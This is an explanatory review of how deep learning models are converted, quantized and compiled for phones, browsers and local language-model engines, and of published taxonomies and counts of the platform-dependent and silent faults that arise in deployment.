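# Platform-dependent faults in deployed deep learning models and their implications for safety assurance

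## What happens to a model between training and a user's device?

A deep learning model is a series of arithmetic steps and the numbers, called weights, that training has set for them. Developers build and train models in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, mostly on servers. The phone, browser or vehicle that later uses the model usually runs a smaller program instead, which reads a different file that a series of tools has produced from the trained model. A mistake in this process, called deployment, can stop a model from running, or change its answers, on one kind of device but not another.

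A platform is the combination of chip, driver, operating system or browser, and runtime that runs a model, including the version of each. The runtime is the software that loads a model file and executes it. The target is the platform on which the developers intend to deploy the model.

### One classifier, from PyTorch to a phone

MobileNetV2 is a small image classifier. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels, or 150,528 numbers. It returns 1,000 scores, one for each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Google uses it as the worked example for LiteRT, the runtime formerly called TensorFlow Lite.

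In PyTorch the classifier is Python code. Export replaces that code with a graph, a fixed arrangement of operators. An operator is one mathematical step, such as a convolution or a matrix multiplication. On the current route to Apple devices, according to Apple's *Core AI PyTorch Extensions (coreai-torch)*, the developer then breaks compound operators into a smaller set of basic ones. A developer can easily export the model in the wrong mode. Many networks contain operators that behave differently in training, such as dropout, which randomly zeroes some values. Ultralytics, which publishes object-detection models, switches each model to evaluation mode in its LiteRT export code, with a comment that export wrappers default to training mode.

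Conversion translates the graph into the format that the runtime reads, which for LiteRT is a single .tflite file. The converter replaces each PyTorch operator with one or more LiteRT operators, but some have no counterpart. Google's *AI Edge Torch* reported that its PyTorch converter covered more than 70 percent of PyTorch's core operators when it launched in 2024. Conversion stops with an error if an operator is missing, but a bad translation can be much harder to notice. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) collected developers' reports from Stack Overflow and GitHub. In one, a model gave worse results after conversion to TensorFlow Lite because of a defective conversion function in TensorFlow 1.10. Upgrading to version 1.11 fixed the problem. Some routes involve several translations. For its embedded boards,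 Qualcomm recommends converting from PyTorch to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange, a common exchange format), then to TensorFlow, and then to LiteRT.

Quantization, which developers often perform during conversion, stores and computes the model's numbers with fewer bits. A typical change is from 32-bit floating point (FP32) to 8-bit integers (INT8), which makes the file about four times smaller. Google's *Post-training quantization* gives the rule that links a stored integer to the number it stands for:

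real value = (stored integer − zero point) × scale

With a scale of 0.05 and a zero point of 10, the stored integer 30 represents 1.0 and 31 represents 1.05, so values in between must be rounded. Stored integers run from −128 to 127, so the largest number available is 5.85, and a larger value such as 9 becomes 5.85. The tool therefore has to choose a suitable scale for every intermediate result. For full integer quantization, it does this by running the model on a calibration set, which Google puts at around 100 to 500 samples. A poor calibration set leads to poor scales. For example, Google's guide includes a dummy set of random numbers for testing, and a developer who forgot to replace it would ship a classifier whose ranges fit noise instead of photographs.

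Compilation fits the graph to a particular chip. *EngineAgent* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how engines that run language models on phones do this. They repack the weights, rearrange data in memory, fuse neighbouring operators into one, and link each resulting operator to a kernel, the code that carries out one operator on one kind of hardware. Image classifiers are rewritten in a similar way. *LiteRT* (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) lets developers compile for a neural processor either before release, for chips they know in advance, or on the user's device when the app first runs, in which case the compiled classifier does not exist before then.

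LiteRT can save compiled GPU code to disk to make later start-ups faster. Google requires the app to label the saved code with a token unique to that model on that device. If an app kept the old token after a model update, it could presumably load code and data from the previous model.

Next, the runtime loads the file and reserves memory for inputs and outputs. The training framework is no longer involved, and the runtime now interprets the file. Version mismatches become apparent at this stage. Chen and colleagues describe models that would not load because the app contained an incompatible version of the framework.

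The runtime then needs a backend (also called a "delegate" or "execution provider"), the part of it that sends operators to a given kind of hardware. In LiteRT, the developer chooses between the CPU, GPU and neural processing unit (NPU) by changing one argument. This changes the computation but not the model file. If the GPU backend lacks an operator, the runtime moves that part of the graph to the CPU. In tests on a Samsung Galaxy S24, Google ran MobileNetV2 entirely on the GPU, but could run only parts of two other image classifiers, ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-Tiny, on it. With LiteRT's older GPU delegate, the only sign of such a split is a warning in the log.

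The backend also determines how an INT8 model's arithmetic is done. The CPU runs the file in integer arithmetic, but that same GPU delegate computes only in floating point, so it converts the stored integers back into floating-point numbers and inserts extra steps between operators to imitate the effect of quantization. Problems at this stage can also originate earlier, when the model is exported. Ultralytics found that the default translation of one indexing operator produces a LiteRT operator that GPU delegates do not implement, and the company addressed the problem in the export code.

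Kernels execute the model's operators. Huang and colleagues note that engineers may write CPU kernels in C++ or assembly and GPU kernels as small graphics programs called shaders, while NPUs usually need the chip vendor's own compiler. Two kernels for the same operator may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently, so tiny discrepancies are normal. A kernel can also exceed the limits of its hardware. In one report that Chen and colleagues collected, a model failed with an error on long input sequences because the GPU lacked the memory for one operator. The model worked after the developer forced it to run on the CPU.

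Finally, the app's own code must shrink the camera image to 224 by 224 pixels, put the colour channels in the right order, scale the brightness values as the training code did and, after the model runs, turn the highest of its 1,000 scores into a word. In training, the image preparation is often kept outside the model, so the converter doesn't include it and developers write it again in Kotlin, Swift or JavaScript. Chen and colleagues traced nearly half of the unexpected results in their collection to mistakes in this code. A quick trial that only checks whether the model runs will not catch them. For example, Google's sample programs feed MobileNetV2 an image of all zeros and then print a message that inference completed successfully, without testing whether the model can recognise objects.

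### How many kinds of platform there are

The same .tflite file could have gone to many other places. Google lists these hardware backends for LiteRT, besides a CPU backend that is the same library everywhere:

| Where the app runs | GPU backends | NPU backends |
|---|---|---|
| Android | OpenCL, OpenGL | Samsung Exynos, Google Tensor, MediaTek, Qualcomm |
| iPhone and Mac | Metal, WebGPU | – |
| Browser | WebGPU | – |
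| Linux | WebGPU, OpenCL | Qualcomm |
| Windows | WebGPU, OpenCL | Intel, Qualcomm |
| Small connected devices | WebGPU | Qualcomm |

Each entry covers further variation. Wang and colleagues mention hundreds of chip variants with NPUs, and on Android, LiteRT uses OpenCL if the phone supports it and OpenGL otherwise. Two users of the same app can therefore be running different GPU code without having chosen to.

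Running a model in a browser adds another layer of software. WebGPU lets a web page use the graphics processor (GPU), and WebAssembly is a compact code format that lets the page run compiled programs on the CPU at close to normal speed. *WebLLM* (Ruan, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses both to run language models inside a web page. Its kernels are the same for every GPU vendor, but the browser still has to translate each kernel for the graphics system underneath, and browsers do this differently. In *Characterizing WebGPU Dispatch Overhead for LLM Inference Across Four GPU Vendors*, Maczan (2026) found that handing one operation to the GPU took about 32 microseconds in Safari and about 1,040 in Firefox. This is a difference in speed rather than in the model's answers, but it shows how much separate software is used to implement the same standard.

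The number formats available on embedded boards also vary. Qualcomm supports 16-bit and 32-bit floating point through the LiteRT GPU delegate, and 32-bit floating point and INT8 through its own delegate.

The software that runs models on devices keeps changing. InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Apple announced Core AI as the official successor to Core ML, its established runtime. Support for new models also varies between runtimes. Huang and colleagues found that two of the four engines they examined for running language models on phones had added Google's Gemma 4 E2B, at first for the CPU only, while the other two did not support it.

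### Faults, failures and plain differences

A fault is a defect in software or configuration that can make a system behave wrongly. A failure is the wrong behaviour that a user or another system observes. In the TensorFlow 1.10 case, the defective conversion function was the fault and the poorer results were the failure. The fault was silent, meaning it produced wrong output without a crash or error message.

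A platform-dependent fault affects some platforms but not others that run the same model. The model that ran out of GPU memory is a clear example, since it worked on the CPU. Many deployment faults are not platform-dependent. If a company uses the same image-preparation code in all its apps, and that code swaps red and blue, the classifier will be wrong on every phone.

When a developer moves a model to a new platform and something goes amiss, one of three things has happened.

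The model may not run. Maczan tried WebLLM in browsers on three operating systems. It worked on Windows and macOS but failed on Linux, where the shaders were incompatible with the graphics system. This kind of failure is inconvenient but obvious.

A deployed model can also run but give wrong results. Chen and colleagues mention apps that returned the same result for every input, and others that returned different results for the same input. A classifier that gives every photograph the same label is clearly broken, even without a reference answer to compare against.

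Faults are hard to judge when a model runs on two platforms but gives different results, and neither is clearly wrong. Suppose a laptop labels a photograph "tabby cat" and a phone labels it "Egyptian cat", and on each device these two ImageNet categories have nearly equal scores. The phone may have a fault, or ordinary rounding may have changed which score was higher. Chen and colleagues warn that a changed result is not always a sign of a fault, particularly after quantization, which deliberately reduces numerical precision. Google advises developers to check that any loss of accuracy stays "within acceptable limits", but leaves them to decide what those limits are.

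Calling the difference a fault therefore requires a specification that states at least which implementation is the reference, which inputs are covered, and how large a departure is tolerable. If the INT8 classifier's error rate is one percentage point higher than the original's, it passes under a limit of two points and fails under a limit of half a point. Huang and colleagues required each newly supported model in their experiments to compile, run on the device, and produce raw scores that agreed with those of a reference implementation. Many apps have no written criterion, so there is not yet any basis for calling the phone's output wrong.

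A physical defect in a chip or a problem in training can also cause wrong answers that look much like those from a software fault in deployment. A software fault should recur on every phone with the same chip model, driver and runtime version, whereas a damaged chip affects only the phone that contains it. This test is less reliable for faults that depend on timing, since they come and go even on sound hardware. A model trained on too few pictures of cats will misclassify cats in PyTorch on the server too, so running the same prepared input through the original model usually shows whether the problem came from training. Developers do mistake training problems for deployment faults. Some of the unexpected results that Chen and colleagues studied went away only when the developer improved the original model.

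### Where the test evidence comes from

Chen and colleagues write that developers usually train a model, measure its accuracy on test data, and deploy it once the accuracy is good enough. The measured accuracy is therefore that of the FP32 model on a server, before conversion, quantization and compilation. Google tells developers to measure again after quantization, but a developer who follows its examples will do so on the CPU, may then switch to the GPU by changing one argument, and cannot test every chip on which customers will run the app.

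Automation does not remove the problem. Huang and colleagues asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add a new vision-language model to an engine that runs models on phones. Codex stopped after an incomplete build and did not validate anything on a device.

This may not matter much for a photo album, but Chen and colleagues note that developers also put such models into driver assistance. There, someone will want to use test results to support claims about how the car behaves. A result such as "The classifier recognised 95 percent of pedestrians in our tests" supports such a claim only if the exported, converted, quantized and compiled model behaves closely enough like the one on the test bench when it runs on the vehicle's own chip with the vehicle's own camera code. That premise needs evidence beyond an accuracy figure measured on the server.

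## How are taxonomies of deployment faults built?

A fault taxonomy is a tree of categories into which researchers sort real faults, with broad groups near the root and specific ones at the leaves. Most taxonomies of deployment faults start from developers' public requests for help. Chen and colleagues, whose collection supplied many of the examples above, built theirs this way from faults in phone apps. Later studies use nearly the same procedure.

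### Collecting the reports

The taxonomies drew on two sources, Stack Overflow and GitHub. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers, where the person who asks can mark one answer as accepted. GitHub hosts software projects, and users report problems with them as "issues", which the maintainers can label and close.

In June 2020, Chen and colleagues downloaded all of Stack Overflow and selected the questions tagged TensorFlow Lite or Core ML. They dropped questions without source code, because questions about faults usually include it. They also dropped questions without an accepted answer, because they wanted cases with a confirmed solution. This left 154 questions on TensorFlow Lite and 149 on Core ML.

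On GitHub, they selected issues using the maintainers' labels. TensorFlow Lite shares a repository with the rest of TensorFlow, so they took the issues with the Lite label. They then removed feature requests, documentation problems, requests for installation instructions, framework bugs and issues still waiting for a response, which left 626. Apple's Core ML repository had fewer labels, so they could remove only framework bugs and issues that were still open, which left 169.

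Tags and labels are crude filters, so two authors read all 1,098 posts. They removed posts unrelated to fixing a problem and posts about fixing a bug in the framework rather than in an app. This left 287 posts, 117 from Stack Overflow and 170 from GitHub.

The rule about framework bugs is hard to apply consistently. The faulty conversion function in TensorFlow 1.10 was a framework defect, but the dataset includes it, presumably because the developer who reported it solved her problem by upgrading.

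### From posts to categories

Open coding means sorting without a ready-made list of categories. Two authors did this together in a pilot covering a random half of the 287 posts. They read everything in each post, including error messages, comments and linked pages, and wrote one short phrase for the symptom and another for the fix. Then they grouped similar phrases, went back to the posts, and regrouped until they agreed on every one. When they could not agree, they asked a colleague with three years' experience of deploying models on mobile devices to arbitrate.

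The same two people then classified the other half of the posts independently, using the categories from the pilot. They put posts that fit no category into one called "Pending", and the arbitrator later helped them classify these. The pending posts led to three new symptom categories and two new fix categories. Some posts described more than one fault, so the final count was 304 faults.

The second half added new categories, so a third batch might have added a few more. Saturation is the point at which further reports stop adding categories, but when it occurs depends on which level of the tree researchers watch. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, studied faults that developers meet when they build and train models. They stopped labelling after a round that added 13 new leaves but no new inner categories.

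### Measuring agreement

Independent labelling lets researchers measure how often two people reach the same verdict. The raw percentage is too flattering, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the sum, across all categories, of the share of posts one labeller put in the category multiplied by the share the other put there. If there are four categories and both labellers use each for a quarter of the posts, chance agreement is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25. If they actually agree on 85 percent of posts, kappa is (0.85 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

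The same 85 percent agreement is weaker evidence of reliability if one category dominates. If there are two categories and both people use the first for 80 percent of posts, chance agreement is 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.53.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, agreement between raters was 0.819 for symptoms and 0.743 for fixes, conventionally called "almost perfect" and "substantial". The lower value for fixes is not surprising, because a symptom is often an error message in the post, while the fix may be buried in a long discussion.

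In *Towards Understanding the Faults of JavaScript-Based Deep Learning Systems*, Quan, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied TensorFlow.js, the version of TensorFlow for browsers and other JavaScript programs. They also used half their issues as a pilot, and two authors then labelled the rest independently in five rounds. Agreement between the two was lower at first, with a kappa of about 0.39 after the first round. After they discussed their disagreements with an arbitrator, kappa reached 0.70 in the second round and stayed above 0.90 in the remaining three.

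Each round used new issues, so the rise in kappa shows that the labellers had learned to apply the categories in the same way, but not that the categories were right. Two people who agreed to blame every wrong answer from a graphics chip on the app's code would reach a perfect kappa and still be wrong each time. The rise also does not show that an outsider would sort the issues as the labellers did. For someone who has only the written definitions, the first-round value is probably a better guide than the last.

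Agreement scores also depend on which reports the labellers are tested on. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, studied programs that give language models access to outside tools through a common standard. They report a kappa of 0.938, but both labellers had already worked through the same 833 discussion threads in earlier rounds. The labellers disagreed on 52 threads, so the raw agreement is also 0.938, and the published figure seems to lack kappa's correction for chance agreement. That correction would be tiny with 27 categories.

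### Symptom, cause, stage or fix

The same fault can fall into different categories depending on what researchers sort by. Chen and colleagues grouped faults first by the deployment stage where they appeared, such as conversion or inference (running the model on an input), and then by symptom. They classified fixes separately and did not build a tree of root causes.

The symptom tree classifies the model that failed on long inputs because the GPU ran short of memory as a "shape/size error" under inference, because the error message was about the input's length. The same leaf contains apps whose developers declared an array with the wrong dimensions, a mistake that would cause a failure on any phone. Since the tree does not separate such mistakes from platform-dependent faults like the GPU one, nobody can use it to count platform-dependent faults.

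Classifying faults by root cause makes platform-dependent ones easier to identify. Quan and colleagues group faults in the execution environment, with separate categories for incompatible devices and incompatible browsers. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied five language model runtimes, including llama.cpp and vLLM, and included a category for incompatible backends.

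Causes are harder to establish than symptoms. Quan and colleagues could not determine the cause of 46 of their 700 faults. To identify causes, Liu and colleagues used call stacks (lists of the functions running at the moment of failure), code changes, developers' comments and attempts to reproduce the bug. All their labelling took more than 500 hours of work.

Error messages can mislead even experienced people. In one of the Stack Overflow posts that Chen and colleagues read, a conversion failed with a message about the shape of the input. Every commenter advised the developer to correct the shape she had specified, but none of their suggestions worked, and upgrading TensorFlow solved the problem. This fault is a shape error if classified by its symptom but a version problem if classified by its fix.

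Sorting faults by fix is also difficult because one cause can have several fixes. Quan and colleagues describe an operator that the WebAssembly backend of TensorFlow.js did not support. An app developer can switch to the backend for WebGL, an older browser interface to the GPU, while the framework's maintainers can add the operator. These two fixes belong to different categories.

The most informative datasets give each fault several labels, because knowing only that an engine crashed gives little indication of whether it would also crash on another machine. Quan and colleagues used six labels: symptom, stage, root cause, fix, the layer of software at fault, and the component of TensorFlow.js involved. Liu and colleagues cross-tabulated symptoms and causes, and found 245 crashes from errors in the engine's functions and 237 from its environment, which includes backends, software versions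 and missing libraries.

### What the filters and samples leave out

The studies do not agree on what counts as a relevant fault.

| Study | Reports before manual filtering | Reports kept | Faults in the framework or engine itself | Mistakes by people using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1,098 | 287 | mostly dropped | kept |
| Quan and colleagues | 1,293 | 684 | kept | kept |
| Liu and colleagues | 958 | 929 | kept | dropped |

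Comparing percentages between these studies is risky because their filters differ. Quan and colleagues found that conversion faults, which are common in phone apps, were rare in their data. They suggest this is because phone models usually come from a server and need converting, whereas developers can train a model directly in JavaScript. That is plausible, but some of the difference may come from the filters. Quan and colleagues counted failures to build TensorFlow.js from source, and each one lowers the share of faults in every other stage.

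Liu and colleagues also sampled differently. They began with 2,488 closed reports that maintainers had labelled as bugs. This was too many to read, so they drew a random sample for each engine, aiming for 95 percent confidence and a margin of error of five percentage points. They drew 292 of vLLM's 1,200 reports and 125 of llama.cpp's 184, which matches the usual formula for that precision, n = 384 / (1 + 383/N), where n is the sample size and N is the number of reports for the engine.

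Random sampling is better than picking popular posts, but it can miss rare faults. If six of vLLM's 1,200 reports describe a type of fault, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that the sample includes none of them. The sample here also doesn't represent the engines in proportion. vLLM accounts for 48 percent of the labelled reports but only 31 percent of the final dataset. This probably matters little for symptoms, which had similar distributions in all five engines, and more for root causes, which differed more between engines.

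Other researchers chose popular or busy projects. Quan and colleagues excluded repositories with fewer than ten stars and forks (GitHub's bookmarks and copies) in total. Only 34 of their 684 issues came from web applications, and the rest came from TensorFlow.js and libraries that use it. Owotogbe and colleagues wanted variety, so they read reports from the 200 repositories with the most fault discussions. They warn against treating their counts as estimates of how common each fault is.

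Keyword filters also discard some relevant reports, but researchers use them to remove the many irrelevant ones. When Humbatova and colleagues checked 100 supposedly relevant items from GitHub, 97 were about ordinary programming matters. They then kept only items that contained at least one of 105 deep learning words, such as "layer" or "tensor". This filter would exclude a developer's report that "the app thinks everything is a dog".

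Tags have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues found very few faults in the code that fetches and prepares a phone's input data, and they suspect that developers ask about these without mentioning deep learning to reach more people who can help. Their rule about accepted answers also removes unsolved problems. This could exclude many platform-dependent faults, since a stranger without the same phone will struggle to reproduce the failure and answer the question. No one seems to have measured the effect.

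All of these reports also describe software as it was when they were written. Chen and colleagues stopped collecting reports in June 2020, before TensorFlow Lite became LiteRT and Apple announced Core AI.

A fault enters these datasets only if it causes a failure that somebody sees, attributes to the software and reports in public, so no choice of filter can recover faults that nobody noticed. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that faults that companies resolve in private leave no trace on GitHub. Silent faults may not be noticed at all. If one phone's GPU backend makes a classifier slightly worse at recognising cats, the phone's owner sees an occasional wrong label and has no server output to compare it with. Public reports therefore almost certainly understate the share of silent faults, and they provide no way to calculate by how much.

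### Checking a taxonomy against other evidence

Interviews can reveal faults that developers never post about. Humbatova and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners after labelling 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow. The interviews contributed 226 of the 375 faults in the final taxonomy, along with 27 leaf categories and two inner categories that were absent from the online material. Many of these concerned training problems, which people seldom discuss as bugs, so interviews about deployment might add less. Chen and colleagues left interviews for future work.

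A survey takes less work but usually tests only whether developers recognise the categories that researchers show them. Owotogbe and colleagues invited about 1,200 developers and received 55 complete responses, or 4.6 percent. Each of the 27 fault types had been encountered by at least a quarter of the respondents, and nobody proposed a new one. According to the abstract, respondents had experienced 20 of the 27 on average, but the detailed results give an average of 44 percent, which is about 12. The figure of 20 may come from the questionnaire, which listed 45 items that the researchers later merged into 27, since 20 is 44 percent of 45.

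Surveys used to validate these taxonomies often have low response rates. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), a taxonomy for programs that learn by trial and error, had 19 respondents, a response rate of 9 percent. People who have struggled with faults may be more willing to answer. Respondents also cannot confirm silent faults that they never noticed.

Using a taxonomy to look for new faults is a stricter test than a survey, because the search can fail. Liu and colleagues generated combinations of settings for llama.cpp, because settings had caused many of the faults in their collection, and watched for the symptoms they had catalogued. They found two bugs that the developers confirmed and fixed. This was a small trial on an engine they had already studied.

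Researchers can also try to reproduce the reported faults. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) examined collections of faults that others assembled for testing debugging tools, mostly from Stack Overflow and GitHub. They checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 of 305 faults met all four conditions. After relaxing the two data conditions for faults in array shapes, they tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49. These faults arose in building and training models, where the code and data are often enough to repeat the failure. Reproducing a platform-dependent fault would also require the original chip, driver and runtime version, which the original report may not list.

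## What faults appear on phones, in browsers and in local language-model engines?

Most deployment faults that developers report are easy to notice because the model fails to convert, load or run. In about 13 to 16 percent of reported faults, the model runs but its output is wrong. These figures come from the 2021 phone study by Chen and colleagues, the 2022 TensorFlow.js study by Quan and colleagues and the 2025 study of language-model engines by Liu and colleagues.

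### Phones

Of the 304 phone faults in the collection, 147 (48.4 percent) arose before the model reached a phone, during conversion, which developers normally do on their own computers. Another 110 (36.2 percent) arose in inference, and 38 (12.5 percent) in integration, when developers build the converted model into an app and load it. The other nine concerned input data or retraining on the phone. Chen and colleagues distinguish 23 categories of symptom within these stages.

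Unsupported operations were the most common conversion fault, at 31.3 percent. TensorFlow Lite and Core ML were newer than the training frameworks and had fewer operators. Some models also contained operators that developers had written themselves. A newer version of the framework solved the problem in about a third of these cases. Otherwise, developers replaced the operator with a supported one, performed the operation outside the model, or deleted it if the model did not need it. TensorFlow Lite also let them add the missing operator to the runtime.

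Another 23 percent of conversion faults involved the names or shapes of the model's inputs and outputs. In one Core ML report, a developer had built a yes-or-no classifier in the Keras framework, where it worked correctly. It returned a single number, the probability that the answer was "1". During conversion she listed two labels, "0" and "1", so the converter required two numbers and stopped with a shape error. She fixed this by changing the model to return a probability for each label.

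The only category that names a particular kind of hardware is "GPU delegate failure", which contains eight of the 38 integration faults. One of these cases shows how a fault can involve several stages:

1. A developer converted a model that included some steps for preparing the input and tidying up the output.
2. The app failed when the developer tried to run the model on the phone's GPU, because the GPU backend did not support some of those steps.
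3. The developer converted the model again, this time naming a later point in the graph as the input and an earlier point as the output. This left the unsupported steps out of the converted file.
4. The shortened model could run on the GPU.

The app's own code presumably had to perform the missing steps instead, which is risky. Chen and colleagues found 39 cases in which an app produced unexpected results without an error, or about 13 percent of all faults. Developers fixed 48.7 percent of these by correcting the code that prepared the input or interpreted the output. Repairing an obvious GPU failure by moving steps into the app's code can therefore introduce a silent fault.

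Some error messages are misleading. One Android developer's model expected a table with one row of 15 numbers. The developer left out a pair of braces, so Java treated the table's outer layer as the list of inputs and passed the model a plain list of 15 numbers. The error message was about memory allocation, so the fault is in the "memory issue" category, although it had nothing to do with how much memory the phone had.

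About 20 percent of the phone faults caused no explicit error or crash. These faults included wrong results, apps that ran too slowly, and conversions that seemed to succeed but changed the model. In six cases, the converted model differed from what developers expected, for example in the number, shape or format of its inputs or outputs.

TensorFlow Lite and Core ML had similar problems overall. Inference accounted for 37 percent of faults in TensorFlow Lite and 35 percent in Core ML. The frameworks differed more on unsupported operations, which made up 18 percent of faults in TensorFlow Lite and 10 percent in Core ML.

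Both frameworks have changed a great deal since June 2020, when these reports end. LiteRT can move unsupported operators to the CPU, so the GPU failure above might now appear only as a slower app. However, *MobileKernelBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can write kernels for phones, describes broad operator support as the main aim of mobile kernel development and the variety of phone hardware as a serious obstacle to it. Unsupported operations are therefore probably still common, but nobody seems to have counted them again.

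Developers also have better tools for finding silent faults. *ExecuTorch* (2026) describes an on-device runtime for PyTorch models. The runtime can record the intermediate values a model computes. If the output is wrong, developers can compare these values with those of a reference model to find where the error begins.

Apps that generate text fail in new ways. In *Less Is More*, Oliveira (2026) describes five days spent adding small language models to an Android word game. The models wrapped their answers in unwanted formatting, produced words of the wrong length, and wrote worse hints as a session went on. He first wanted the model to write whole puzzles, but in the end asked it only for three short hints about words from a prepared list. Most of these failures come from the limits of small models and would probably occur on any phone. He measured performance on only one phone, a Pixel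 7 Pro, so the study provides little evidence about differences between phones.

### Browsers

Quan and colleagues' results show that browser software is independent of the device only in a limited sense, although they call applications written in JavaScript "platform-agnostic and device-agnostic". People often describe browser software this way because the same web page opens on a laptop, a tablet or a phone.

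The 700 faults in their collection divide by symptom as follows:

| Symptom | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 318 | 45.4% |
| Failure to build or start the software | 141 | 20.1% |
| Poor performance | 117 | 16.7% |
| Incorrect functionality | 111 | 15.9% |
| Errors in documentation | 13 | 1.9% |

About 26 percent of the crashes were either browser and device errors or failed fetches. A browser or device error can mean that a feature is missing, as when WebGL did not work on a 2018 MacBook Pro. A failed fetch means that the page could not obtain a file it needed, such as the model, often because browsers stop web pages from reading files on the user's disk. All the major browsers have this rule, so many failed fetches are not evidence against device independence.

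Quan and colleagues attribute 94 faults to TensorFlow.js's poor support for particular environments. Of these, 41 involved particular devices or operating systems, 28 involved browsers, 14 involved cross-platform app toolkits, and 11 came from limits of WebGL. In one case, a system gave abnormal results on computers with Intel HD Graphics.

Some platform-dependent faults are in other categories. The study classes 20 faults as programming mistakes because the code did not properly check which environment it was running in. One application worked in Chrome and Edge but failed in Opera. The TensorFlow.js function that tests for a mobile device relied on a "window" object, which did not exist in a background script in Opera. The maintainers fixed the fault by adding a second way to check.

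These total 114 faults, or 16 percent of the collection. Another 28 came from packaging settings meant to let the same code run in different environments, such as a browser and a server. Including them raises the share to 20 percent. The real share is probably higher, because some of the 46 faults caused by missing operators affected only one backend. For example, TensorFlow.js could not compute remainders with its WebAssembly backend.

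Backends were a common source of faults. Quan and colleagues traced 389 faults to TensorFlow.js itself, and 185 of those to its backends. WebGL accounted for 68 and WebAssembly for 52, while the WebGPU and plain JavaScript backends had 21 between them.

The study found 24 faults in memory management, mainly in code that uses WebGL. With WebGL, TensorFlow.js stores a model's numbers in areas of GPU memory called textures, which the browser does not free automatically. If the program does not release them, its memory use keeps growing. One operator for analysing sound leaked memory this way because it did not release some of its intermediate results in time.

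In another 51 faults, TensorFlow.js installed correctly but could not start a backend. The cause was sometimes an incompatible browser or device and sometimes a bug in TensorFlow.js. Updates can also break a working system. In one case, a small GPU program no longer compiled after an upgrade from version 3.5.0 to 3.6.0.

Silent faults are the most direct evidence against device independence. In 38 cases, or 5 percent of the collection, the same software gave different results on different backends, platforms or devices. Another 28 cases involved poor accuracy on some data, and in nine the output was infinite or empty. The study also describes an operator meant to detect invalid numbers that returned "false" when given one, so any code that relied on it to reject invalid numbers would have let them through.

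Developers fixed 39 faults by changing the device or browser and 31 by changing the backend. The developer of a public website can change the backend but not the browsers visitors use.

Developers can therefore write one program for many devices but cannot assume it will behave the same on all of them. Few of the issues came from web applications, so the 16 percent figure should not be read as the chance of a platform-dependent fault in a web app.

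The study covers issues from before December 2021, when WebGPU was still new. LiteRT now uses WebGPU for GPU work in browsers, so WebGL's faults may matter less. WebGPU also has compatibility problems, such as the shader failures that stopped Maczan from running WebLLM on Linux. Firefox was also much slower than Chrome at running a whole model. On one Windows laptop, it produced about nine tokens (short pieces of text) per second and Chrome produced about 51, but the runs were too short for exact figures.

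Maczan also compared the results of three types of WebGPU operator with those from a CPU and found no difference larger than 0.0002. This is reassuring about those operators, but it does not show that a whole model would give the same answers in every browser. Researchers are also working on ways to test whether WebGPU software follows the standard (*Dynamic Conformance Testing of WebGPU Through Specification-Driven Mutation*, 2026).

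A brief search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that classify faults in LiteRT, Core ML, WebGPU or ONNX Runtime Web (the browser version of ONNX Runtime). The best available fault counts for phones and browsers are therefore about five years old.

### Local language-model engines

The evidence on language-model engines is newer, but much of it concerns servers. Liu and colleagues studied 929 bugs in five engines. Three of these, vLLM, DeepSpeed and TensorRT-LLM, mainly run on servers. The other two, llama.cpp and MLC-LLM, are designed to run almost anywhere, including on personal computers and phones, and account for 338 of the bugs, or 36 percent.

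Crashes made up 65 percent of the symptoms, unexpected output 13 percent, features that did not work 11 percent, abnormal performance 6 percent, hangs 4 percent, and what the study calls silent errors 1 percent. Testing only for crashes would miss about 35 percent of the reported problems.

Correlations above 0.9 between the five engines' symptoms suggest that the overall figures are a reasonable guide to local engines too. This evidence is limited because there are only six symptom categories and crashes are by far the largest, so any two engines whose faults mostly cause crashes will have a high correlation. The correlations for root causes were lower, but all were above 0.5.

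How easy a bug is to notice depends on the stage at which it occurs. During setup, 97 percent of bugs caused a crash. For example, llama.cpp would not compile on one computer because files for Accelerate, Apple's mathematics library, were missing. Of the 132 conversion bugs, 82 percent caused a crash, but 22 produced a faulty model file. Eight of these files looked complete and came with no warning. One user gave llama.cpp a broken model file, and the engine converted it without reporting a problem.

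The study's "silent error" category contains only 12 bugs, which are hidden defects such as these. The study counts the 122 cases of unexpected output separately, although most of them also involved wrong output without a crash or error message.

Many of these wrong outputs were still easy to spot. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at 102 bugs that affected the generated text:

| What was wrong with the text | Bugs |
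|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Meaningless text | 20 |
| Different text when it should have been the same | 17 |
| Much too short or too long | 15 |
| Endless repetition | 13 |

Of the 102 bugs, 70 produce garbled, meaningless or endlessly repeated text, which anyone who reads the output will notice. The 17 cases of inconsistent text are harder to detect, because someone has to run the model at least twice and compare the results. In these cases, the text changed with the optimisation method or the environment even though users had turned off all randomness. A bug that makes fluent answers slightly less accurate would be even harder to notice.

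Separating platform-specific causes from general ones takes some care. The study assigned 1,053 causes to the 929 bugs, because some bugs had more than one:

| Type of cause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the engine's functions | 432 | 41% |
| Environment | 301 | 29% |
| Configuration | 242 | 23% |
| Handling of input and output | 41 | 4% |
| Management of memory and other resources | 37 | 4% |

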